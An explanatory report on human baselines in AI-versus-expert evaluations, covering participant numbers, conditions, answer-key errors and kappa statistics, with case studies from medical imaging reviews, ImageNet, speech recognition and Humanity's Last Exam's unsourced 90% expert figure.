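# Missing human baselines in evaluations that claim AI matches or beats experts

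## What a human baseline is and what it must contain

Researchers and companies often describe the ability of an artificial intelligence (AI) system by comparing it with people, for example by saying that it reads scans as well as doctors or answers science questions better than scientists. Such a comparison requires a human baseline, which is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same task as the AI, under stated conditions. The task usually comes from a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule that researchers use to compare AI systems.

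If a paper reports that a model scores 85% on a benchmark and experts score 75%, a reader needs to know who the experts were and how many took the test before believing that the model is better. The reader also needs to know whether the experts could use the internet, a textbook or an AI assistant, how long they had, and whether anyone paid them to try hard. It also matters whether they answered every question, a sample, or only the questions in their own specialty, and who decided the correct answers. Changing some of these details could raise the experts' score above 85%.

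### The people and the conditions

Two published schemes turn such questions into requirements. *BetterBench* (2024), which grades the quality of benchmarks, gives 15 points to a benchmark whose makers report human performance and explain how they obtained the figure, 10 for a number without an explanation, 5 for a passing mention, and 0 if they neither mention human performance nor explain its absence. The explanation should include whether the group was average or expert, but even the top grade requires no minimum group size. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) requires a good deal more detail from company reports on whether an AI model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. A report with a human baseline must give at least the number of participants, their qualifications, their scores, the time they had and the resources they could use. For full credit,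 it must also give the recruitment method, the uncertainty in the scores, the incentives and the time participants actually spent. A company with no baseline must explain why (the test might be illegal to run on people, or models might already be far above experts) and offer another comparison.

The number of experts matters because the invented 75% score depends partly on chance, both in which questions were asked and in which experts answered them. With 100 questions, the first source of chance gives the score a margin of error of about 8.5 points either way. More questions would shrink that margin but would not reduce the error from which experts took part. If experts in the field differ from one another with a standard deviation of 10 points, the average score of two experts has a standard error of about 7 points, and the average of fifteen has one of about 2.6.

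Some human baselines come from just two people. *IdeaAMBIG* (2026) is a benchmark that tests the ability to spot gaps in a research plan that would stop someone from carrying it out. For its human baseline, two machine-learning researchers judged 100 items, and a third reviewer settled their disagreements. Settling disagreements between raters, through discussion or another expert, is called adjudication. An adjudicated score measures the performance of a small team, and a typical researcher working alone would probably do worse.

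*ABC-Bench* (2026), a biosecurity benchmark, is a useful model because it describes its human baseline in enough detail for readers to assess it. It recruited biologists with a doctorate or equivalent industry experience, required at least two years of programming in Python, and checked résumés. Participants had at most five hours per task and received $200 for each task they finished. *ABC-Bench* banned AI help and enforced the ban by using screenshots from the freelancing platform and comparing submissions with answers written by AI models. Some of these choices are open to criticism. For example, a flat fee rewards finishing a task more than getting it right.

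Pay can distort a baseline in ways its designers do not expect. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) tested members of the public on small wordless games whose rules the player has to work out. Participants got $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session and $5 more for each game they solved. A few raced through the games and dropped the hard ones to look for easier ones, apparently because they had misread the incentive. The foundation removed their sessions from the analysis, since keeping them would have made people look worse at the games than they are.

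Tool use is now the hardest condition to set, because so many professionals work with AI. *ABC-Bench* bans AI help, so its baseline measures what people can do without it. A baseline that allows an AI assistant is suited to testing whether a model alone does better than a person working as people now do. The human score is then presumably higher, and a reader who mistakes it for a measure of unaided skill will overrate the people.

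Time pressure, poor tools and weak motivation generally lower the human score, which makes the AI look better by comparison. In a test of medical skill, a low baseline oversells the product. In a test of dangerous knowledge, it can lead a company to overstate the model's risk, as McCaslin and colleagues point out.

### The right answers, and how far people agree on them

Scoring a test requires a reference standard, which is the set of answers that count as correct for people and AI alike, such as biopsy results or a panel's verdicts. The reference standard can itself be wrong, so the error rate of a person or system can differ from their observed error rate. The error rate is the share of cases in which their answer differs from the truth, and the observed error rate is the share in which it differs from the reference standard. Suppose a doctor is right on 95% of yes-or-no cases, the reference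 standard is right on 90%, and their mistakes are unrelated. The two will agree on 86% of cases, so the doctor's observed error rate will be 14%, nearly three times the true 5%.

Where no biopsy or similar check exists, the reference standard is often somebody's opinion, and it becomes important to know how far opinions coincide. Inter-rater agreement is how often two or more people who judge the same cases independently give the same answer. Suppose two readers judge 1,000 X-ray films, and each calls 100 of them positive:

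| | Reader B: positive | Reader B: negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader A: positive | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Reader A: negative | 40 | 860 | 900 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The two readers agree on 60 positives and 860 negatives, or 92% of the films. Most of that agreement could arise by chance, because most films are negative and both readers know it. Two people who each called one film in ten positive at random would both say "positive" on 1% of films (0.1 × 0.1) and "negative" on 81% (0.9 × 0.9), so they would agree on 82% without looking at any of them.

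Cohen's kappa is the agreement between two raters after subtracting what chance alone would produce, as a fraction of the most they could have achieved beyond chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance level, so these readers were a little over halfway from chance to perfect agreement. In *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026), two reviewers independently sorted 730 published recommendations on how to evaluate AI, with kappas between 0.865 and 0.895. Kappa also depends on how common positives are. If each of the two film readers had called half the films positive and they had still agreed on 92%, chance agreement would have been 50% and kappa 0.84. Comparing kappas from a clinic where disease is rare with kappas from a test set where it is common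 is therefore risky. A high kappa also doesn't show that the raters are right, since two people trained in the same way can make the same mistake.

If a biopsy result replaces Reader B, the same table describes Reader A's accuracy. Sensitivity is the share of cases with the condition that the reader correctly flags, here 60 of 100, or 60%. Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that the reader correctly clears, here 860 of 900, or about 96%. Overall accuracy is 92%, even though Reader A misses four in ten patients with the condition. Somebody who cleared every film without looking would score 90%. Many comparisons between AI and doctors give sensitivity and specificity from a reader study, in which clinicians read a fixed set of past images outside their normal work. If the reference standard is another radiologist's opinion, as it often is for chest X-rays, Reader A's 40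 "misses" may include films that Reader A read correctly.

### Three faults that need different repairs

A claim that AI matches or beats experts can fail because nobody measured the experts, somebody measured them badly, or the answer key is unsound.

When an evaluation has no human baseline, an assumed score usually takes its place. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) charts human and AI scores on several benchmarks. For two of them, one on office work and one on household tasks for robots, it puts the human score at 100% because the designers meant the tasks to be routine for people. It discloses this assumption in a note under the chart. People make mistakes in routine work and sometimes give up, so an assumed 100% overstates human performance, and only a test could show by how much. *IdeaAMBIG* does have a human baseline, but it is weak because it includes only two researchers. Recruiting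 more people would strengthen it.

Recruiting more people does not help if the reference standard is faulty. In *On Benchmarking Human-like Intelligence in Machines*, Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025) gave 117 people recruited online 30 items from each of nine benchmarks on matters such as irony, moral judgment and social situations. On average, the participants' answers matched the official labels 69.7% of the time. When the task was to tell supportive remarks from unsupportive ones, they matched 45% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing. One item in that task was the remark "There's nothing wrong with the quotations or discussing her art", which the benchmark labels unsupportive. Participants gave it an average of 69 on a scale where 100 means definitely supportive. A model that had learned to reproduce the labels would beat the average participant on these benchmarks by about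 30 points without understanding people any better. However, Ying and colleagues deliberately chose subjective tasks, and their participants moved sliders instead of picking from the original options, so the 69.7% figure should not be applied to exams with definite answers.

A "human-level" system is as accurate as people are, while a "human-like" one also resembles people in its mistakes and hesitations, and might be less accurate for that reason. Claims about beating experts concern only accuracy.

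### Whose level is "human level"?

Even with a sound baseline, whether a model beats humans depends on which humans it is compared with. Suppose the invented 75% was the average of five specialists, who scored 62%, 70%, 75%, 79% and 89% on yes-or-no questions. At 85%, the model beats the average specialist but loses to the best one. It would probably also lose to a panel. If five people are each right 75% of the time and make unrelated mistakes, their majority vote is right about 90% of the time. A real panel gains less, because specialists tend to get the same hard cases wrong. An untrained adult who guessed would score 50%.

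In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) measured how well AI models plan machine-learning experiments and interpret the results, using the best human attempt on each task as the baseline. They recruited 24 researchers for eight tasks, with at least two per task, paid each for 4 to 16 hours of preparatory reading, and barred AI help in designing or interpreting experiments. Anthropic's model Opus 5.5 matched the baseline with 2.3 times less computing time (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). That factor averages up to six model runs per task, and comparing a model's average with the humans' best favours the humans. But each baseline was the best of only two or three people. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of two people is on average about 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of ten about 1.54. Ten researchers per task would have made the baseline higher, and the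 lower end of the interval is already close to 1, where the model would have no advantage.

The ARC puzzles, from the same foundation as the wordless games, show that a group of people can together solve far more than its average member. *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that the average person scored 60% on that version, but that at least two people had solved each task. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a LessWrong post, cites a study of 1,729 online workers who averaged 64% on one set of ARC puzzles. For 99% of those puzzles, at least one of the ten workers who tried the puzzle solved it. In both cases, a system that scored 80% would be well above the average person, even though nearly every puzzle can be solved by someone.

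For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation had ten people try each game and considered it for inclusion only if at least two finished every level. It therefore states that humans can solve 100% of the games. This bar is lower than it sounds, because a game that each person had only a 30% chance of finishing would clear it 85% of the time. The foundation uses a different, stricter baseline to score AI systems. It ranks the people who completed a given level by the number of moves they needed and takes the middle one, the third of four or five, which excludes anyone who never completed the level. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from September 2026, reports that this model used fewer moves than the median tested human on 96% of levels. Its overall score was 62.7% with one testing set-up and 99.9% with another that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. The human baseline was the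 same both times, so the AI's conditions need to be stated as carefully as the people's.

Two proposals from 2026 try to settle the choice of comparison group in advance. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, concerns artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI with the full range of human mental abilities. It proposes testing a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, using the same instructions, answer format and tools as the AI. For each of ten mental faculties, such as memory, reasoning and social cognition, the researchers would calculate what share of the sample the system outperforms. A system above the median on all ten matches at least half the sample, and one at the 99th percentile on all ten matches almost anyone in it. The advantage is that a position in a known distribution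 replaces "human level". The method needs large samples, because among 100 people the 99th percentile depends on the top one or two. It also cannot replace a specialist baseline. Far fewer than one adult in a hundred is a radiologist, so a system could outscore 99% of such a sample at reading X-rays and still be worse than almost every radiologist.

In *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) propose the whole world's population as the baseline. On their logarithmic scale, a question's difficulty depends on the share of people who would get it right. With a base of 10, a question that one person in ten can answer is at level 1, and one that only one in a thousand can answer is at level 3. Nobody has tested a representative sample of humanity, so Romero and colleagues start from existing results, including the international school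 tests PISA and TIMSS, and ask language models to estimate how the world would have done, given what is known about the people who took each test.

They checked the method by having the models predict a full group's results from those of a subgroup. On a set of reasoning puzzles, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 for the subgroup's unadjusted results. On TIMSS, which spans many countries, the predictions were off by 12 to 16 points. These predictions also correlated less closely with the true results (around 0.5 to 0.7) than the unadjusted subgroup results did (about 0.83), so the adjustment seems to have made the estimates worse on the data that best resembles the world population. Until someone tests a broader sample of people, the world figures are a language model's estimate of human performance and cannot serve as a measured baseline.

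## How often a human baseline is measured, and on how many people

*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 445 conference papers that introduced or substantially changed a language-model benchmark, and found that 32.4% compared models with people. Only 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. The review does not report how many papers did both, but at most 16.0% could have. So at least half of the papers with a human baseline gave no indication of how much of the difference between people and models could be due to chance.

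The papers came from six leading conferences on machine learning and language processing, and the latest date from 2024. The team searched the titles and abstracts of 46,114 papers, used a language model to discard those that did not fit, and divided the remaining 522 among 29 expert reviewers, who kept 445. Most papers had only one main reviewer. In a sample of 46 papers reviewed twice, agreement between reviews was moderate, with a version of kappa averaging 0.52 across 30 questions. Whether a paper tested people is easier to settle than most of the other questions, such as whether a concept has a widely agreed definition, so the 32.4% figure is probably more reliable than that average suggests.

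The lack of a human baseline is not necessarily a flaw in the other two thirds of the papers. A benchmark can rank models by how often they produce harmful answers, or by how well they follow formatting instructions, without a human score. The missing baseline becomes a problem when someone later uses such a benchmark to compare a model with professionals. Bean and colleagues did not count how many of the papers without a baseline made any claim about people, so their figure is not a count of unsupported claims.

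The 32.4% is also a generous figure, because reviewers recorded only whether a paper presented a human baseline. A baseline from two of the author's colleagues therefore counts the same as one from fifty specialists. The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review, which include some of the best-known comparisons with experts, and it cannot show whether practice has improved since 2024. *AppSci-Bench* (2026), which tests how well language models build AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks) for business users, still describes non-AI baselines as rare in benchmarks of agents.

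### Medical imaging

Researchers who study AI that reads scans have more reason to test people, because doctors already do that job. Nagendran, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial intelligence versus clinicians*, reviewed 81 studies of deep learning, a kind of AI that learns to recognise patterns from raw images. They included only studies that tested at least one expert, so their review cannot show how often researchers skip the human baseline. The median study tested four experts, and at least a quarter tested two or fewer. Yet 61 of the 81 abstracts described the AI as at least comparable to clinicians: 23 called it superior, 13 comparable or better, and 25 comparable. None of the 23 abstracts that claimed superiority said the result needed confirmation in a prospective trial, which follows new patients instead of reusing old records.

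In 33 of the studies, the clinicians saw only the image. The AI usually did too, but a doctor at work would normally also know the patient's history. The human scores in those studies therefore probably understate how well the same doctors perform in a clinic, which favours the AI.

Nagendran and colleagues found only two published randomised trials, and one of them shows how much an AI's accuracy can fall outside the laboratory. It enrolled 350 children at eye clinics in China and compared an AI system for diagnosing cataracts with senior consultants. The AI was right about the diagnosis 87% of the time and the consultants 99%. On whether to operate or wait, the AI was right 71% of the time and the consultants 97%. In an earlier, non-randomised test, the same AI had scored 98% on diagnosis and 93% on treatment. Those scores were 11 and 22 points higher than its results in the trial, so comparing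 its earlier diagnosis score with the consultants' 99% would have shown a gap of 1 point instead of 12. The AI was faster, however, and patients got a diagnosis in 2.8 minutes on average instead of 8.5.

More recent reviews that did not require a human comparison give a better idea of how often it is missing. Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Image-based artificial intelligence for preoperative differentiation of pancreatic cancer from pancreatitis*, covered 28 studies of AI that tells pancreatic cancer from an inflamed pancreas. Eight compared the AI with clinicians, and the other 20 made no comparison or did not report one. Lu and colleagues conclude that AI exceeds what conventional imaging typically achieves, but most of the studies they reviewed give no clinicians' score on the same patients to support that.

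The review *Artificial intelligence demonstrates comparable diagnostic accuracy to radiologists* pooled 31 studies of AI that looks for torn knee ligaments on MRI scans, but only four supplied usable data on radiologists. The other 27 either tested no human readers or reported their results in a form that the reviewers could not combine. The title may well be right, but its comparison with radiologists rests on far fewer studies than a reader would assume from the total.

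*AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support* (Wadie, Zakher and colleagues, 2026) reviews 20 studies of AI used with portable devices such as handheld ultrasound, which staff without specialist training can use at the bedside or in a village clinic. Eight studies compared the AI only with the reference standard, five with specialists, two with expert panels, three with non-specialists, and two with standard care. The review reports that AI let non-specialists take over specialist work in 13 of the studies, and describes their performance as specialist-level. At most seven studies had specialists or an expert panel to compare with, so in at least six of the 13, "specialist-level" must mean something other than a specialist's measured score, perhaps good agreement with the reference standard.

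The share of studies with a human baseline is higher in *Externally validated and clinically useful machine learning algorithms to support patient-related decision-making*, a review of cancer care. Of its 56 studies, 40 compared a model with clinicians, 15 compared it with established clinical tools, and one did both. But the review included only studies that had assessed a model's usefulness to clinicians, and comparing the model with clinicians was one of the two ways to do that. The comparisons involved an average of 12 clinicians, or about 10 without one study that had 109.

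Even reviews that look specifically for comparisons with people find many papers without one. *Artificial Intelligence Versus Human Interpretation in Diagnostic Radiology* rejected 24 of the 73 papers read in full because they had no human comparison. *Comparative Performance of Artificial Intelligence and Radiologists*, which covers lung and breast lesions, assessed 126 reports and rejected 38 as retrospective studies without a radiologist for comparison. Both shares are around 30%, and both may be too low, because papers rejected for other reasons could also have lacked a human baseline. Across the pancreas, knee and portable-imaging reviews, the share of studies without a usable human comparison ran from 40% to 87%. Those reviews differ too much in subject and method for an average to be meaningful.

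### What four experts can establish

The studies that Nagendran and colleagues reviewed had a median of four experts. Suppose four experts score 65, 70, 80 and 85 on a test, for a mean of 75. A model scores 85, and its developers announce that it beats experts by ten points.

The claim is about experts in general, so the four have to stand in for a whole profession. Their scores have a standard deviation of 9.1, and dividing by the square root of four gives a standard error of 4.6. With a large sample, a 95% interval would extend 1.96 standard errors either side of the mean. Four people give only a rough idea of how much experts vary, so the correct multiplier (from Student's t-distribution) is 3.18:

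75 ± 3.18 × 4.6 ≈ 75 ± 14.5, or about 60 to 90

The average for the profession could plausibly be 62, which would put a model that scores 85 far ahead, or 88, which would put it behind. The result therefore doesn't show that the model is better than the average expert or equal to one. This matters for the 25 abstracts that called AI "comparable", because a test with four experts will often miss a real difference.

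In this example, a few more experts would be enough to show a difference. With the same spread of scores, six experts would give an interval of about 65.4 to 84.6, which just excludes the model's 85. To show that a model scoring 80 beats the experts' mean of 75, the researchers would need 16 experts. These numbers are valid only if the experts are a random sample of their profession, which volunteers from the researchers' own hospital are not. They also leave out the error in the model's score.

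If only two experts take the test and they score 70 and 80, the multiplier rises to 12.7 and the interval runs from about 11 to past 100, so the scores give almost no information about the profession's average. The interval from four experts is narrow enough that a model scoring 95 would lie outside it. If the four experts are a random draw from the profession, there is also an 87.5% chance that the profession's median lies between their lowest and highest scores, because it falls outside that range only when all four score on the same side of it.

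### The average practitioner or the best one

In *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026), whether AI beats humans depends on which humans it is compared with. The benchmark covers equipment in large buildings, such as air-handling units and chillers. When sensor readings break a rule, a technician has to decide what is wrong and what to do about it. Each question gives the readings and asks which of several options fits best. Nine engineering practitioners answered 40 of these questions, with four options each and no outside resources. They averaged 45.0%, with individual scores ranging from 25.0%, the score expected from guessing, to 67.5%.

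De Silva and colleagues compared 29 language models with these people on the same 40 questions:

| Human rival | Score | Models that scored higher | Models significantly higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the nine | 45.0% | 21 of 29 | 6 |
| Best of the nine | 67.5% | 7 of 29 | 0 |

Most models beat practitioners, but none was shown to beat the best practitioner. The top model scored 80% on 40 questions, with only five more correct answers than the best person, and its 95% interval runs from about 65% to 90%.

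Both human scores are less certain than they look. The significance tests treat the average of 45.0% as exact, but with nine people the 95% interval for the average practitioner is about 35% to 55%. The best score is partly luck, because if nine people all had a true level of 45%, the highest score among them on 40 questions would probably still be in the mid-50s. The top scorer here did better than that, so some of the lead is presumably real, but that person would probably score lower on a second test.

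The answer key raises a larger doubt. On 12 of the 40 questions, none of the nine practitioners chose the official answer, although the engineers who wrote the underlying rules had graded all 12 as entry-level. If all nine had guessed at random, they would all have missed only about three of the 40 questions (7.5%), so something drew them towards the wrong options. De Silva and colleagues take this as evidence that the benchmark needs specialist knowledge, and the leading model did get 10 of the 12 right. Some of the official answers may also be debatable, since a program assembled the questions and took the wrong options from other rules. Testing certified specialists would settle this, but the panel had none. Without those 12 questions, the practitioners' average would have been 64%. If the answer key is at fault, the published baseline understates their score by up to 19 points.

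The best score came from someone who claimed only basic familiarity with the field, while the four people who reported working with air handlers or chillers averaged 41.9%. A baseline labelled "practitioners" can therefore hide as much variation as one labelled "experts".

*AppSci-Bench* had two people attempt each task, with a soft limit of four hours. They could use an AI coding assistant that ran Claude Opus 4.8. The agent also ran Opus 4.8, so the test compares a model with people who could use the same model. The agent did worse than the stronger of the two people on most tasks, and on three it did no better than either. Its score was the average of three successful attempts, which would favour it if other attempts failed. Two people per task are too few to show whether the stronger one was a typical professional or an unusually good one.

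### Earlier claims of human parity

The best-known human baseline in computer vision came mostly from one person. ImageNet is a collection of photographs that a system must sort into 1,000 categories, usually with five guesses allowed per image. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2015) reported a human error rate of 5.1%. One annotator produced that figure by labelling 1,500 images after practising on 500. A second annotator, who had practised on 100, got 12.0% of 258 images wrong. In the same year, Microsoft researchers reported an error rate of 4.94% in a paper whose title claimed that their system surpassed human-level performance. The sampling error on 1,500 images is about 1.1 percentage points either way, so a lead of 0.16 points was weak evidence that the system beat even the first annotator, though it would have easily beaten the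 second. The 5.1% was a demanding standard for a casual viewer, but nobody knew what error rate a group of equally practised people would have had.

Two teams measured human error in transcribing the same telephone recordings and got different results. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (2016), by Xiong, Droppo and colleagues at Microsoft, reported that professional transcribers got 5.9% of words wrong in conversations between strangers and 11.3% in calls between friends and relatives. Microsoft's system matched or slightly beat both figures. The next year, Saon, Kurata and colleagues at IBM repeated the human test in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* and obtained 5.1% and 6.8%, using the best of three transcribers after a further quality check. IBM's own system fell short of both figures, with error rates of 5.5% and 10.3%.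 On calls between friends and relatives, IBM's human error rate was 4.5 points lower than Microsoft's, so the Microsoft system that had matched the first baseline was well short of the second. Microsoft's baseline is probably closer to what a customer would have received, since IBM's reflects careful work by a very good transcriber.

Sometimes nobody has measured human performance at all. In May 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told reporters that AI models "probably hallucinate less than humans", meaning that they state fewer falsehoods as fact. According to TechCrunch, he presented this as a suspicion and said the answer depends on how one measures it. TechCrunch's report mentions no measurement behind the remark. Tests of hallucination mostly compare models with one another. To check the remark, researchers would have to give people and models the same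 questions and the same freedom to answer "I don't know", and decide whether people may look things up. The result would depend heavily on the questions, because a model that invents a citation is making a different kind of error from a person who misremembers a date.

### What current guidance asks for

Official guidance on AI testing mentions human baselines but sets few requirements for them. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, published in July 2026 by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, sets out best practice for outside evaluators who run existing benchmarks. The network's members are the European Union and nine countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan. Where an evaluation compares AI with an alternative, the guide calls a validated baseline such as human performance "beneficial" and says it should be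 "statistically robust", but it does not define robustness or set a minimum number of people. It also does not cover how to test whether AI performs specialised tasks at a professional level or how to interpret results, both of which bear directly on claims about experts. The STREAM standard from McCaslin and colleagues is stricter because it requires companies to describe their human baseline or explain why they have none.

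Medical research has more detailed rules, but most of them concern the AI system and the reference standard, meaning the answers the AI is scored against. TRIPOD+AI, a 2024 checklist for studies of prediction models, updates the checklist that Nagendran and colleagues used to grade their 81 studies. Under TRIPOD+AI, if determining a patient's true outcome takes judgment, the study should report the qualifications of the people who determined it. Those people set the reference standard, and a study can satisfy the checklist without testing any clinician against the AI. STARD-AI, a 2025 checklist for studies of diagnostic accuracy, has a similar emphasis. Randomised trials are the exception because they need a control group, and the CONSORT-AI reporting rules require a description of the care that group received.

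The tools reviewers use to judge study quality have the same gap. Lu et al. and Wadie et al. both used QUADAS-2, which rates the risk of bias in four areas: patient selection, the test under study, the reference standard, and the flow of patients through the study. None of these covers whether anyone measured human performance. A study of AI alone can therefore earn a good rating as a test of accuracy, and a later reader may take that rating as support for a comparison with doctors that the study did not include.

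## Humanity's Last Exam and the 90% expert score

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 academic questions on subjects from algebra to Biblical Hebrew. The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI released it in January 2025. Journalists and researchers have since compared AI models with human experts who supposedly score about 90% on it, but nobody appears to have measured that score.

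### How the exam was built

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how the benchmark was made, and *Nature* published a later version as *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026). The organisers asked for original questions with short, checkable answers that a web search would not quickly turn up. They offered $5,000 for each of the 50 best questions, $500 for each of the next 500, and co-authorship to anyone whose question they accepted. Nearly 1,000 people contributed, mostly professors, researchers and holders of graduate degrees. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam, and about a quarter of the questions are multiple choice.

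Before submitting a question, a contributor had to try it on several leading models. If the question called for an exact answer, every model had to get it wrong. If it was multiple choice, one model could get it right, to allow for a lucky guess. Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions met this requirement.

Each question then received one to three reviews from people with a graduate degree in the field, who suggested improvements, and the organisers and expert reviewers picked the final set. The reviewers mainly had to check that the question followed the guidelines, and did not have to confirm that the official answer was right. Their instructions excused them from fully checking a contributor's reasoning if that would take more than five minutes.

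The organisers left much of the error-finding until after the release, when they paid members of the public to report mistakes. This programme ended in March 2025, according to Scale AI's *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025). They also looked for questions that a model could answer only with a search tool, and removed those that a person could easily find online. They replaced some of the deleted questions from a reserve pool and settled on a final set of 2,500 in April.

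### Why the first AI scores were low

The organisers of Humanity's Last Exam used four models to help reject questions before testing the same models on the finished exam. GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. This kind of screening lowers scores. For example, if experts write 1,000 questions and the organisers remove the 800 that a model can answer, the model will score 0% on the rest, even though it could answer 80% of the original set. The four models scored above zero largely because a model can give different answers to the same question on different tries. The *Nature* paper acknowledges that the low scores are partly by design.

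The filter only partly explains the low scores. DeepSeek R1, which was not used in the filtering, scored only 8.5% on the questions without images. The exam was therefore hard for other models of that time too, although models trained on similar material tend to fail on the same questions.

None of this shows how well people would do. A model can fail a question because it depends on very rare knowledge, which most specialists would also lack, or because of a quirk in how models read diagrams or notation, in which case a student might find it easy. The organisers neither removed questions that people could answer nor kept only those that a second expert had solved. One published question is how many paired tendons a particular small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports. The person who wrote it knows the answer, but many professional ornithologists probably do not.

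### Where the 90% figure comes from

Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) said in February that human experts score around 90% in their own domains, but gave no source. In June, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* that experts had answered 90% of the questions correctly and leading models only 10%. Perrett and colleagues, whose own experiment compares an AI model with statisticians, cite the *Nature* paper for both numbers.

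The *Nature* paper does not report a 90% score for experts. Its main text and methods section give no human score and describe no panel of experts sitting the exam, and the same is true of the September 2025 version of the preprint. The closest thing is an audit in which, according to the *Nature* paper, the organisers recruited students from top American universities to solve samples of 200 questions in full. (The preprint gives 300 questions and calls the auditors expert reviewers.) When an auditor flagged an error, the organisers, the question's author and the auditors discussed it until they agreed. The published disagreement rate of 15.4% measures doubts about the official answers. It cannot be converted into a human score, because a student who got a question wrong and then accepted the official answer would not count as disagreeing.

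The origin of the 90% figure is therefore unknown, and the two explanations given here are conjecture. Someone may have misread the paper's abstract, which states that models score more than 90% on an older benchmark, Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU). A University of Sydney article (2026) makes this comparison correctly, reporting that chatbots score above 90% on popular tests and far lower on the new exam. Someone may instead have borrowed the expert score for MMLU itself, which its makers estimated at 89.8%.

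The phrase "in their respective domains" also leaves the breadth of a domain undefined. If the hummingbird question's domain is the anatomy of hummingbird tails, a few people in the world would count as experts and most of them might get it right, but the expert score would be far lower if the domain is biology. Live Science gives its figure without describing who answered which questions.

The 10% that Perrett and colleagues give for models was also out of date, since the paper they cite lists GPT-5 at 25.3%. They use the gap between 10% and 90% to argue that models do much worse on questions missing from their training data. But the organisers had removed questions that models could answer, so the first scores would have been low even if no model had ever seen a benchmark question in training.

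### How many of the official answers are wrong

The filter probably raised the share of wrong answers in the answer key. When the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly is marked wrong, so faulty questions pass the filter easily. Suppose 50 of 1,000 submitted questions have a wrong official answer, and models can solve 80% of the other 950. The filter then keeps 190 sound questions and almost all of the 50 faulty ones. The share of wrong answers rises from 5% to about 21%, unless reviewers catch them.

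In 2025, FutureHouse, which builds AI agents that search scientific literature, checked the exam's text-only chemistry and biology questions using human experts and its own AI tools. It concluded that published research directly contradicted 29% (±3.7 points) of the official answers. One question asked which noble gas was the rarest on Earth in 2002, as a share of terrestrial matter, and the official answer was oganesson. FutureHouse objected that scientists have made only a few atoms of oganesson, that the element is probably a solid, and that published tables of Earth's noble gases leave it out. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reported that FutureHouse then released a smaller, vetted set of questions.

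The exam's organisers responded by reviewing biology, chemistry and health questions themselves, and found a disagreement rate of about 18%. The rate rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's result, when they counted a question as disputed if even one reviewer dissented. They prefer the lower figure because sometimes one reviewer knew of a decades-old paper that settled the question and the others had missed it. They also note that some questions draw on contributors' own laboratory experience, which a literature search may not confirm. Both points are fair, but an answer that nobody else can confirm is a weak reference standard. Biology, medicine and chemistry make up about 18% of the exam, so none of these rates should be applied to the whole exam.

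In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Alibaba checked all 2,500 questions. They had outside specialists examine each one, compared the official answer with repeated attempts by several AI models, and left the final decision to their own experts. They passed 668 questions as released, revised 1,143, and marked 689 as uncertain. Not all of the 73% that were revised or marked uncertain have wrong answers. Some revisions changed only the explanation attached to an answer, which does not affect scoring, and others repaired notation. Many of the uncertain questions are in physics, engineering and the humanities, where the team often could not settle whether the answer was right.

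Zhai and colleagues also tested models on the old and new versions of the text-only questions. Where they had changed the question or the official answer, scores rose from 8–20% to 43–52%. Across the whole text-only exam, six of the seven models with published results gained 8 to 10 points. Dividing the gain on the whole exam by the gain on the changed questions implies that the team had changed the question or official answer for roughly a quarter of the exam.

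Some of that gain may be an artefact. The team used the models' answers to find suspicious questions, so official answers that the models disagreed with got more scrutiny than those they agreed with. One of Alibaba's own Qwen models was in the comparison, but it gained 8.2 points, slightly less than most of the other models.

### The highest score a perfect expert could get

If 15% of the official answers are wrong, an expert who knows the right answer to every question will score about 85%. The same arithmetic gives a ceiling for each of the audits:

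| Who checked | Questions covered | Disputed answers | Score of a flawless expert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exam's organisers | Whole public exam | 15.4% | about 85% |
| Exam's organisers, after discussion | Biology, chemistry and health | 18% | 82% |
| Exam's organisers, one dissent enough | Biology, chemistry and health | 25% | 75% |
| FutureHouse | Text-only chemistry and biology | 29% | 71% |

These ceilings assume that every disputed answer is wrong and that a flawless expert never matches the key when the key is wrong. Some disputed answers are surely right, which would raise the ceiling. The 15.4% is also uncertain. If it rests on 200 questions, its margin of error is about 5 points either way, so the ceiling for the whole exam could be anywhere from about 80% to 90%. Even so, real experts could average 90% only if they made almost no mistakes and the ceiling were near the top of that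 range. With a ceiling of 85%, they would have to get every correctly keyed question right and also match the key's wrong answer on about a third of the others.

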